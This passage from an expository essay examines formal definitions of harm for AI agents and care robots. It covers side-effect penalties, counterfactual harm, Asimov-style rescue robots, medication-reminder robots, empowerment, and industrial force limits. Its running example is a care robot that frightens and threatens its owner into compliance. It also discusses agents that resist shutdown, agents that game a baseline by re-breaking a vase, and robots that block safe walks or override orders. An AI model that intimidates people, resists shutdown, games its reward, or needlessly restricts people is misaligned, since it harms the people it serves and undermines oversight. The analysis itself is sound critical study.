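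These constraints work well for files, but the agent protects only the facts on its list. If the care robot's list contains "she is uninjured" and nothing about fear, the planner will accept a plan that terrifies the woman. Adding "she is not afraid" would help only if the designer had also recorded which actions frighten people, because the planner uses only the effects written into its description of each action. And if the woman was already a little afraid when the robot arrived, "she is not afraid" was false at the start, so the constraint doesn't prevent any increase in her fear.

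Weld and Etzioni themselves questioned whether constraints of this kind were the right way to represent harm, and how an agent could handle trade-offs without heavy computation. They were most concerned about their assumptions that the agent knows everything relevant about the world and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They also considered having the agent stop people from harming themselves, but expected users to find this "extremely annoying".

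### Penalising change in general

Nobody can list everything an agent might disrupt, so later researchers proposed penalising an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, such as by breaking a vase while crossing a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent its task reward minus β times d, where d is the deviation of the current state from a baseline state and β is a weight. They preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

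Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\{R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\}.$$

Here s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline state, and S is the set of all states. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if the agent can never get there. Otherwise, it shrinks by a constant factor for each step needed to reach y. The designer can turn this discounting off, so that R is 1 for every state the agent is sure to reach eventually.

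Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in grid worlds, toy environments where a simulated agent moves from square to square. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Without a penalty, the agent took the short route. With relative reachability, it took the longer one, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, failed this test because both routes made an exact return impossible and so received the maximum penalty.

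Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general measure, attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which amount to goals the agent could have had but does not. The agent then pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

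R is the task reward. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could prevent the shutdown without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve.

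The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes together with the ability to achieve others.

Whether such a penalty would count frightening a person depends first on how the agent represents the world. Suppose the care robot's model has ten states, one for each combination of five rooms and a vase that is whole or broken. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, so relative reachability without discounting gives a penalty of 5/10, or 0.5. Now replace the vase with the woman's mood, either calm or afraid. If the model leaves mood out, frightening her adds no penalty. If the model includes mood but she eventually calms down, every state remains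 reachable and the penalty is still zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 20 extra steps before she is calm, the penalty is at most about 0.09, and it would reach 0.5 only if she could never be calm again.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the states that people value most and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. This could make her calm count for more than the vase, but it would bring back the question of how much fear matters.

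Both penalties also track the robot's abilities rather than the woman's welfare. Her fear affects them only if it changes what the robot can do. If she locks the robot in a cupboard, it loses options and the penalty applies. If she is so frightened that she does whatever it tells her, it gains options, and relative reachability does not penalize gains. Attainable utility preservation would penalize the gain, but it would also penalize a harmless one. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is getting her to take pills, and a threat raises the reward the robot could expect for this from 5 to 8. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the deduction is 0.67 × 3/5, or about 0.4. If a kind explanation of the medicine made her equally cooperative, the deduction would be the same.

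One of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds contains a person, who paces back and forth across the agent's path. If the agent bumps into the person, the person disappears. Nothing else can happen to this person, so an agent's success in this world doesn't show whether it would avoid frightening people.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a more recent variant that replaces the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller AI models, and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action. A designer could include a rating of distress among the scores, but would then have to measure distress.

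### Comparing with what would have happened

Philosophers have a definition that concerns the person directly. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. It requires a causal model of how actions lead to outcomes, a utility function that gives the value of each outcome to the person, and a default action for comparison. If the agent took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

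$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here ā is the default action, y\* is an outcome it might have produced, and U is utility. The formula averages how much better each possible y\* would have been for this person, weighted by probability. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero here and go into a separate formula for benefit.

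Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Half of the remaining 40% recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% also survive. An agent that considered only survival rates would have no reason to prefer either treatment.

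To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues assume that three independent factors determine each patient's outcome. Half the patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. If the default is no treatment, 1,000 patients would divide as follows.

| Result compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
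| Would have died, but survive | 300 | 400 |
| Would have survived, but die | 0 | 100 |
| Survive either way | 500 | 400 |
| Die either way | 200 | 100 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any increase in harm in return for an equal increase in benefit. They instead propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility. When λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, which fits the preference they attribute to doctors.

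The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. The harm from treatment 2 would be zero if all the allergic patients would have died anyway, and 0.2 if all of them would have recovered without treatment. A randomised trial would show the same survival rates in every case, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that outcome data alone cannot determine such harm, although the data can put an upper limit on it. The same limitation applies to comparing the average distress of people with and without a care robot.

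They also tested the approach on a more realistic problem, choosing a dose of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a statistical model fitted to randomised trials to compare each dose with no drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but a somewhat lower dose cut the expected harm, as they define it, by 90% and reduced the treatment effect by only 2%. Comparing average effects alone would not have identified this lower dose.

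### Several causes at once

Counterexamples to the comparative account led the philosopher Ben Bradley to call harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommend replacing it with clearer notions. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) think many of the difficulties come from a crude understanding of causation.

In one of Bradley's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The simple comparison therefore implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which seems wrong.

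Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets an analyst hold some facts as they actually were while changing others. In fact, the cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack counts as the cause of his death. Their definition of harm then has two conditions, plus a third for what they call strict harm:

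- The actual outcome o is worse for the person than a default utility d, so u(o) < d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so u(o) < u(o′).
- For strict harm, the outcome o″ that the alternative would really have produced, with nothing held fixed, is no worse than o, so u(o) ≤ u(o″).

Richens and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. They compare the theft with a world in which Alice steals nothing and Eve leaves Bob alone, as she actually did. In that world Bob still has his clubs, so Alice harmed him. They call this a path-specific measure because it leaves out the part of Alice's effect on Bob that runs through Eve.

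Beckers and colleagues object that an analyst who can choose which paths to leave out has too much freedom to obtain the answer they want. Richens and colleagues think some freedom is unavoidable, and give two stories to show why. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Both stories have the same causal structure, and the same utilities if the three possible outcomes are worth 2, 1 and 0. The direct harm is 1 in each case, and the total harm, which includes what Eve would have done, is 0. Yet many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. If they are right, a formula based only on causes and utilities cannot distinguish the two cases without further instructions.

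Holding facts fixed can also produce odd results. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river within range of two enemy snipers. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But if the analyst holds fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier under Beckers and colleagues' definition.

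The condition for strict harm deals with actions that prevent something worse. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose driver, Bob, is injured when it steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car. They assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence, and 0 to hitting the car. Hitting the fence harmed Bob, since he would have been unhurt if he had hit neither. But the manufacturer can reply that the harm was not strict, because without the swerve he would have hit the car. Bob answers that an alert would have given him time to steer around it. If alerting him counts as an available action and he is right that he could have avoided the car, the harm was strict. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives the car had, but it does not settle their dispute.

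Care robots would raise the same questions. If a robot frightens its owner by warning her about ice an hour before her daughter would have phoned with the same warning, both methods can still count the robot's warning as harmful. The maker might argue that the warning prevented a fall, and the family might reply that a gentler one would have worked as well.

### Choosing the baseline

The comparative account also makes it hard to distinguish harm from a failure to benefit. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems strange to say that Batman harmed him.

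Both papers solve this problem through the default. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Robin's utility without new clubs, so his outcome is not below it. If Batman had bought Robin clubs at the start of every season, the default could reasonably be higher, and Batman keeping them could count as harm. A waiter who receives no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues use default actions in much the same way. If a customer has already paid for the clubs, the shop assistant's default action is to hand them over.

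Researchers disagree about which kind of default works better. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the formula compares the doctor's action with itself and gives zero harm, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the proper thing to do. To find out whether the medicine harmed the patient, they would compare it with no medicine.

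Default utilities also have a problem, as the example of the two treatments shows. If the default utility is survival and treatment 2 is available, then treatment 1 harms 160 of the 200 patients who die after receiving it, because those 160 would have survived on treatment 2. Yet treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. Richens and colleagues would say that it merely benefited these patients less than treatment 2 would have. Their view seems closer to how people normally talk about medicines, but comparing treatment 1 with treatment 2 would make sense for a doctor who could tell in advance which treatment would work.

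Researchers working on side-effect penalties ran into the same difficulty, because a penalty for change also needs a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in their grid worlds, the first of which was the starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The starting state cannot be restored once the customer has eaten the dish, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty took it off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

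The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This avoids the problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But in another world, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a care robot with this baseline, rewarded for calming a frightened woman, could have a reason to frighten her again afterwards.

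The remaining baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and it passed both tests. It fails when doing nothing is dangerous. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent is driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel would cause a crash. Under this baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

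The choice of baseline could determine whether the robot harmed the woman who no longer leaves her house. Suppose her well-being is now 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. This number and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Well-being | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Her life before the robot came | 6 | 1 |
| Her life now if the robot had never come | 4 | 0 |
| Her life now with a patient human carer | 8 | 3 |
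| Her life now if the robot had kept quiet today | 5 | 0 |

Each comparison has some merit. Comparing her life before and after is easy, but it counts the effects of a hard winter or an unrelated illness as harm done by the robot. The maker will probably prefer to compare her with a woman who has no robot, and by that standard the robot has helped her. Her family may prefer the comparison with a human carer, especially if they could have paid for one. The last baseline is the most troubling because she is already too frightened to go out, so one fewer warning would change nothing. A robot that judged its warnings one at a time could find each recent one harmless even if together they had kept her indoors.

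Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement over the default as a strength of their definition, because it makes the source of a dispute explicit. This is useful to a court or a regulator, which can hear arguments before it chooses. A robot has to act without waiting for such arguments, so its designer must choose the baseline in advance and ought to state which one the harm rule uses.

### Where the values come from

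Even with an agreed baseline, the formulas need a number for how good or bad each outcome is. Richens and colleagues list the utility function, which assigns these numbers, as an input alongside the causal model and the default action. Beckers and colleagues also assume that someone supplies it, but leave open whose view it should reflect. They suggest, for example, that an analyst considering a parent's refusal to give a child ice cream might use the parent's idea of what is good for the child.

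The worked examples mostly use outcomes that are easy to value. In the two-treatment example, survival counts as 1 and death as 0, so a patient who recovers after weeks of terror has the same utility as one who recovers in comfort. In the aripiprazole model, utility is the reduction in symptom severity, so a side effect that left those symptoms unchanged would not count as harm, however distressing it was. Both definitions allow a designer to include distress, but the designer would first have to measure it with questionnaires, observations and bodily signals, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

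When an action could harm many people, a designer must also decide how to combine the individual harms. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up each person's harm, weighted by its probability, is not always appropriate. Making 10,000 owners slightly more anxious could produce the same total as making a few desperate, and a designer may not want to treat those results as equal.

Whether an action counts as harmful can depend on the utility function. Of the care robot's four ways of getting its owner to take her medicine, suppose asking gently is the default and the robot gives the nursing-home warning instead. If utility is the task score minus her true distress, asking gently is worth 5 and the warning 0.5, so the warning causes a harm of 4.5. If utility is the task score minus her reported distress, asking gently is still worth 5 but the warning is worth 8.5, so the same formula gives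 no harm and a benefit of 3.5.

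## Robots programmed to keep people out of danger

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics is probably the best-known harm rule. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless this would break the First Law, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this would break either of the others. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) traces the three laws to Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". In 1985 Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which puts humanity as a whole above any individual.

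Asimov wrote stories about how his laws of robotics fail, and roboticists rarely propose them for real machines. Researchers still return to them because preventing harm seems an obvious place to start. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) puts the four laws into a prompt and asks a language model whether an answer complies with them. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) expresses the First Law mathematically, as an agent whose only preference is to prevent humans from coming to harm. Weld and Etzioni's software agent, inspired by the same law, protected a list of facts about files. A robot that moves among people also has to predict where they are going, and its programmer has to decide what "injure", "harm" and "inaction" mean.

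### Predicting the results of an action

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a robot they built that simulates each of its possible actions before choosing one. In their introductory example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and the robot has four possible actions. A simulator called a consequence engine predicts how each action would affect the robot and the person. The robot then scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

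| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot does whatever is safest for itself. Otherwise it picks the move with the lowest danger score for the person. In this example it moves ahead and right and bumps into her. The First Law, read literally, forbids both bumping into her and letting her fall, so the robot needs the danger scores to choose between them.

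The scores cover only physical danger. Someone who sees a robot driving straight at her may be badly frightened, but the collision would still score 4. Adding a score for fright would not necessarily improve the rule. If the collision scored 4 for injury and 7 for fright, the total of 11 would be higher than the score for falling into the hole, and the robot would let her fall.

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, that only the rescuing robot could detect. Twice a second, this robot simulated about 30 possible moves up to 10 seconds ahead. It calculated the scores from distances, because there were too many moves to write a table by hand. In every run, it rescued the stand-in by driving close enough to set off the stand-in's obstacle avoidance, which turned it away from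 the hole.

The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in the other 42%, and *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes one of these failures as showing "really great dithering". Many of the successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the simulator sometimes detected danger to one stand-in before the other. A rule for breaking ties would have helped, but Winfield and colleagues left it out because they thought the choice of whom to save should be based on ethics, not engineering.

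Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, added the other two laws and used NAO robots, which are small humanoids. A separate "ethical layer" checks the options that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. For each option, it predicts where the person will end up and calculates her safety as

$$I = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}},$$

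where d is her distance in metres from the dangerous spot. Her safety is 0.08 at the spot itself, 0.5 at a distance of 25 cm and 0.92 at half a metre. If it is 0.75 or less, which means that she ends up within about 36 cm of the danger, the robot ranks the option by her safety alone. Above 0.75, the ranking depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it is following her orders. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

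Each of the four experiments used one stand-in for a person. The robot avoided a dangerous place when nothing else was at stake, but went there when the stand-in ordered it to. It also approached danger to block the stand-in's path. When an order conflicted with a rescue, the robot carried out the rescue first and then obeyed. The experiments show that the robot's priorities work in a simple arena with two possible destinations, where the direction of the stand-in's gaze is enough for the robot to tell which one the stand-in is heading for.

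Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot's model of a person could predict her emotions, which the robot could then take into account. They also mention RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her out of bed. But the model they built assumes only that the person walks in a straight line, is less safe near the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot, and prefers the robot to follow her orders. This preference is the only mental state in the model, and it counts as 1 if the robot obeys, −1 if it disobeys and 0 if she gave no order. A calm person and a terrified one would have the same safety score if both stopped half a metre from the danger.

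### The Bergen grid world

In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) investigated the problems that arise in turning the First Law into a program. At the University of Bergen, they simulated a human and a robot on a grid of 15 by 15 squares, some containing lava. Each walked towards its own goal, one square at a time and never diagonally. The human took the shortest route, even if it led through lava.

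They defined the terms of the law as follows:

- To injure a person is to move into the square she occupies.
- To allow her to come to harm is to let her enter a lava square.
- Inaction is making no attempt to stop her.

A program can easily check the first two by looking at the grid. But the robot has to act before the person reaches the lava, and it has no information about her goal or route, only which way she is facing and how far she is from the lava. Someone on a zigzag path can enter lava without having faced it beforehand, so Alvarez and colleagues also used a distance threshold. In their main scenario, a person six squares from lava was in low danger, and a person four squares away or closer was in high danger. The robot moved to intercept her as soon as she was in low danger.

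This worked when the person was heading for the lava. The robot left its own route, blocked hers and then went on to its goal. The researchers then reduced the lava to two squares and moved the person's goal so that her route passed close to the lava but never through it. The robot still tried to stop her. This did not break the First Law as they had coded it, because the robot had not entered her square, she had not entered the lava, and the law did not count against blocking someone who was safe.

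The area that counts as dangerous grows quickly with the threshold. If the only lava is in the central square of the grid, a threshold of two squares covers about 5% of the remaining squares, four covers 18%, and six covers 38%. But a small threshold gives the robot little time to act. In the Bergen simulation, the robot moved no faster than the person, so it could not catch up with her from behind.

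Alvarez and colleagues did not report how often the robot failed or interfered needlessly, so the numbers in this table are invented. In the table, 10 of 100 walks would end in lava and the other 90 would pass it safely.

| Threshold | Missed rescues (out of 10) | Safe walks blocked (out of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 8 | 5 |
| 2 squares | 6 | 20 |
| 4 squares | 2 | 45 |
| 6 squares | 0 | 70 |

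A designer who counts only deaths will choose a threshold of six squares. Someone who thinks blocking a safe walk is more than 8% as bad as a death would prefer four. Few people would consider a blocked walk that bad, so the six-square threshold is reasonable when lava is this common.

Real homes are much safer than this grid. Suppose only one walk in 10,000 would end in a serious injury, and the robot's rates of success and interference stay the same. Widening the threshold from four squares to six would then block about 14,000 more safe walks for each additional injury it prevented. The wider threshold would still be better under the First Law, because the law gives no weight to blocked walks.

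The Second Law would not help the person either. If she ordered the robot to get out of her way, it would conclude that obeying her might allow her to come to harm, and it would ignore the order.

In another scenario, Alvarez and colleagues put two people in danger. Their robot went to the one in greater danger, or, if both were in equal danger, to the last one the program had considered. This avoids the dithering in Winfield's experiment, but the order in which a program considers people is a poor reason to choose between them. The researchers also asked whether a robot that tries to rescue someone and fails has broken the law. Under their definitions, a failed rescue does not count as inaction, even though the person is harmed.

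Alvarez and colleagues concluded that the law's idea of harm was incomplete. They pointed out that a robot could protect its owners by locking them in, or by scaring them into staying at home, much as the care robot did with its 82-year-old owner. They wanted the definition to include psychological harm, or harm as the individual perceives it, and suggested counting losses of autonomy, privacy and fairness as harms.

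They also noted that one person may experience as help what another experiences as a violation of her autonomy, so users would have to set part of the rule themselves. The law would then lose the simplicity and universality that make it attractive. This seems a smaller loss than they suggest, because the law they coded was never universal. Somebody had to choose six squares, and a user who can change that number at least has some control over how often the robot blocks her. The harder problem is finding out what she would want, especially if she is afraid of the robot.

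They also proposed letting the robot watch a person for a while before it intervenes, as long as this is safe. That should reduce needless blocking, but the robot would still ignore any distress it caused by intervening.

### Weighing harm against autonomy

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had already built a robot that counts interfering with a person as a drawback. They describe it in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010). The robot, also a NAO, brings a patient her medicine and reminds her to take it. If she refuses, it can remind her again, accept her decision, or email an overseer, usually a doctor.

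The robot has three duties: to prevent any harm from missing the medicine, to secure the medicine's benefits, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one normally applies but another can override it in a particular case.

The overseer supplies five pieces of information:

- when the patient should take the medicine
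- the most harm that could result if she does not take it
- how long it would take for that harm to occur
- the most benefit she could expect from it
- how long it would take for that benefit to be lost

The robot uses these five inputs to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and the levels change over time. It needs degrees because a strong violation of a duty differs ethically from a weak one, as Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* explains. The level for autonomy depends on the robot's own behaviour, not on any of the five inputs, since the robot violates the patient's autonomy if it reminds her too often or contacts the overseer too soon.

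The Andersons used machine learning to decide which duty should prevail. They gave a program a set of cases in which people had already judged what was right, and it derived a principle that fitted those judgements. For the reminder robot, the principle was to challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. Anderson et al. used the same approach in *MedEthEx* for a program that advises healthcare workers.

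The next example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of the calculation. Suppose a patient refuses her medicine at 9 am, and both harm and lost benefit then grow at a steady rate. The robot reminds her again when either reaches 1 and emails the doctor when either reaches 2. The email has a higher threshold because it intrudes more on her autonomy.

| | Heart medicine | Vitamin tablet |
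|---|---|---|
| Greatest harm | 4, after 8 hours | 0 |
| Greatest benefit | 3, lost after 12 hours | 1, lost after 12 hours |
| Robot reminds her again | 11 am | 9 pm |
| Robot emails the doctor | 1 pm | Never |

The harm from missing the heart medicine grows by 0.5 an hour, reaching 1 after two hours and 2 after four. A patient who misses the vitamin tablet loses only a small benefit, which never justifies an email. If the doctor had rated the greatest harm from missing the heart medicine at 8 instead of 4, the robot would have sent the email at 11 am. The patient's privacy therefore depends partly on how cautiously the doctor fills in the form.

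A doctor can often estimate reasonably well how soon a missed dose becomes dangerous and how serious the result could be. Medical knowledge helps much less in predicting how a particular patient will feel about the robot's behaviour. One patient may be glad that the doctor will hear about a missed dose, while another may be terrified that the email will lead to being moved into a nursing home. A doctor also can't look up how much loss of autonomy is as bad as a given amount of medical harm. The robot gets that comparison from the judgements in its training cases, which may not match the patient's priorities.

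Even so, the duty to respect autonomy can protect the patient from some distress. The Andersons' robot has no measure of how upsetting constant reminders are, but it would have a reason not to sound an alarm every minute, as the care robot in the earlier example did, because constant reminders violate autonomy. It also cannot threaten the patient, because threats are not among its few possible actions.

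The Andersons imagined a more capable version for care homes, called EthEl. In their description of its day, a distressed resident asks EthEl to find a nurse, and the robot interrupts its other tasks because ignoring her would violate its duty to prevent harm. Distress thus counts as a reason to act, at least when a resident asks for help. By 2017 they were presenting a design with seven duties, including one to prevent immobility. This duty would give a care robot a reason to encourage its owner to move about, but no way to detect whether she was afraid.

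The Andersons thought that machines should not make decisions on their own when ethicists disagree about what is permissible. This limit is sensible for a machine that reminds people to take medicine, but it would also rule out many decisions that involve distress, because people often disagree about how much distress a medical benefit can justify.

### Keeping people's options open

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, doubt that robots can reliably interpret a word like "harm", over which even lawyers argue. They propose that a robot should instead preserve a person's empowerment, which is the amount of influence her actions can have on what she later perceives. The definition comes from information theory:

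$$E(r) = \max_{p(a \mid r)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t \mid r).$$

Here r is the state of the world, A_t is the person's action, and S_{t+1} is what she perceives afterwards. I is the mutual information between A_t and S_{t+1}, which measures in bits how much the action determines the perception. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, p(a | r). The same definition works for a sequence of actions. The robot estimates how its behaviour would affect this number and acts to keep it high.

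The calculation is easy if each choice leads with certainty to a different square and the person can tell the squares apart. Mutual information is the uncertainty about where she will end up, minus the uncertainty that remains once her choice is known. The remaining uncertainty is zero, because her choice determines the square. The initial uncertainty is greatest when all n squares are equally likely, in which case it equals log₂ n bits.

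Suppose a woman can reach 16 squares in her next few steps. Her empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If a robot stands in a doorway and leaves her only four reachable squares, her empowerment falls to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to stay out of the doorway, even if she had no plans to go through it. Reducing her options from four squares to one would also lower her empowerment by 2 bits, so the measure gives a lot of weight to a person's last few choices.

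A robot can cause the same loss without closing off any squares. If it jostles her so that she lands at random in one of four neighbouring squares, she controls only which of four groups of squares she ends up in, so her empowerment is again 2 bits.

This penalizes needless blocking, which the Bergen grid did not. It also takes account of the woman's abilities, whereas the side-effect penalties in the previous section tracked only the robot's. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets her pass, and it falls when the robot stands so close that it gets in her way. *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, a Scientific American essay from the same research group, adds that the principle would let a robot push someone out of the way of a falling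 object. It would also count against confining people for their own safety, as the robots do in the film *I, Robot*.

Empowerment may be related to distress. Salge and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman's argument that people suffer mentally when their actions seem to make no difference. They also cite a study in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration. A robot that preserved empowerment might therefore prevent some of the distress that comes from feeling helpless.

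The empowerment formula could miss fear entirely, because it assumes that the person is free to choose any action. It measures what she could do rather than what she is likely to do. If a care robot frightens its owner into staying indoors, the door is still unlocked and she can still reach the same 16 squares, so her empowerment is still 4 bits. A designer could leave out the squares she is too frightened to enter, but would first have to find out which ones they are. A robot could also insult or humiliate her without reducing the number of squares she can reach.

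The number of options is also a poor measure of their value. The woman loses 2 bits whether the 12 squares she can no longer reach are all empty corridor or include the way to her daughter's house. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the result depends on which of a person's senses the designer includes. If the model covers only her position, the robot will protect only her ability to move around.

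The designer must also choose how far ahead the robot looks. Six weeks in a plaster cast reduce a patient's options now but may give her more later, and a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would count only the lost options. Salge and Polani think their principle best suits short-term interactions and do not present it as a complete account of ethical behaviour. They have demonstrated it mainly in simple simulations, partly because the calculation becomes much harder as the robot has more possible actions and looks further ahead.

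### A robot that counts hurt feelings as harm

Asimov had already considered what might happen if a robot treated hurt feelings as harm. In "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault gives a robot called Herbie the ability to read minds. Herbie knows what people hope to hear, so it tells them that, true or not. It tells the roboticist Susan Calvin that a colleague is in love with her. He is not, and the lie hurts her badly. When she confronts Herbie with the fact that its lies also hurt people, it cannot resolve the conflict and becomes catatonic.

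Herbie has better information about distress than any questionnaire or camera could provide, but it mistakenly considers only how people will feel when they hear its answer. Suppose the truth would cause Calvin 3 points of distress today, while a lie would cause none today but 8 points when she discovers it. A robot that added up distress over time would tell her the truth. But if it discounted future distress by 1% a day, it would lie if it expected her to take at least 98 days to find out.

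Herbie's rule is also absolute, forbidding even slight harm. Winfield's robot could choose a collision that scored 4 over a fall that scored 10. If Herbie could compare harms in the same way, it could tell Calvin the truth, accepting 3 points of distress to avoid 8. Because its rule does not allow this, Herbie has no permissible answer once it understands that lies hurt too.

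## Pain limits for robots that work beside people

Factories used to keep industrial robots behind fences, because an arm strong enough to lift an engine block can crush a person. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have developed lighter robots that share a workspace with people, where nobody can rule out contact. The limits on how hard these robots may press or strike a person are probably the best example of a measurable harm rule that works.

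The limits appear in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2016) describes collaborative operation as a developing field and expects the values to change in later editions. The specification covers four ways for people and robots to work together, but only one, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person.

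### Limits on force, pressure and speed

Force is the robot's total push, in newtons, and pressure is the force on each square centimetre of skin. A robot must stay within limits on both, because the same force produces much higher pressure through the corner of a tool than through a padded arm. When a robot clamps part of the body, the force limit is 65 N for the face, 140 N for the hand and 160 N for the forearm. The pressure limit is 110 N/cm² at the chewing muscle and 270 N/cm² at the index fingertip of the non-dominant hand.

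Clamping means the robot traps part of the body, for example between its arm and a table, so the pressure builds slowly and continues. In a brief impact, the person can recoil and the contact lasts less than half a second. People tolerate more force for such a short time, and the specification generally allows twice as much as for clamping, or 280 N for the hand and 320 N for the forearm.

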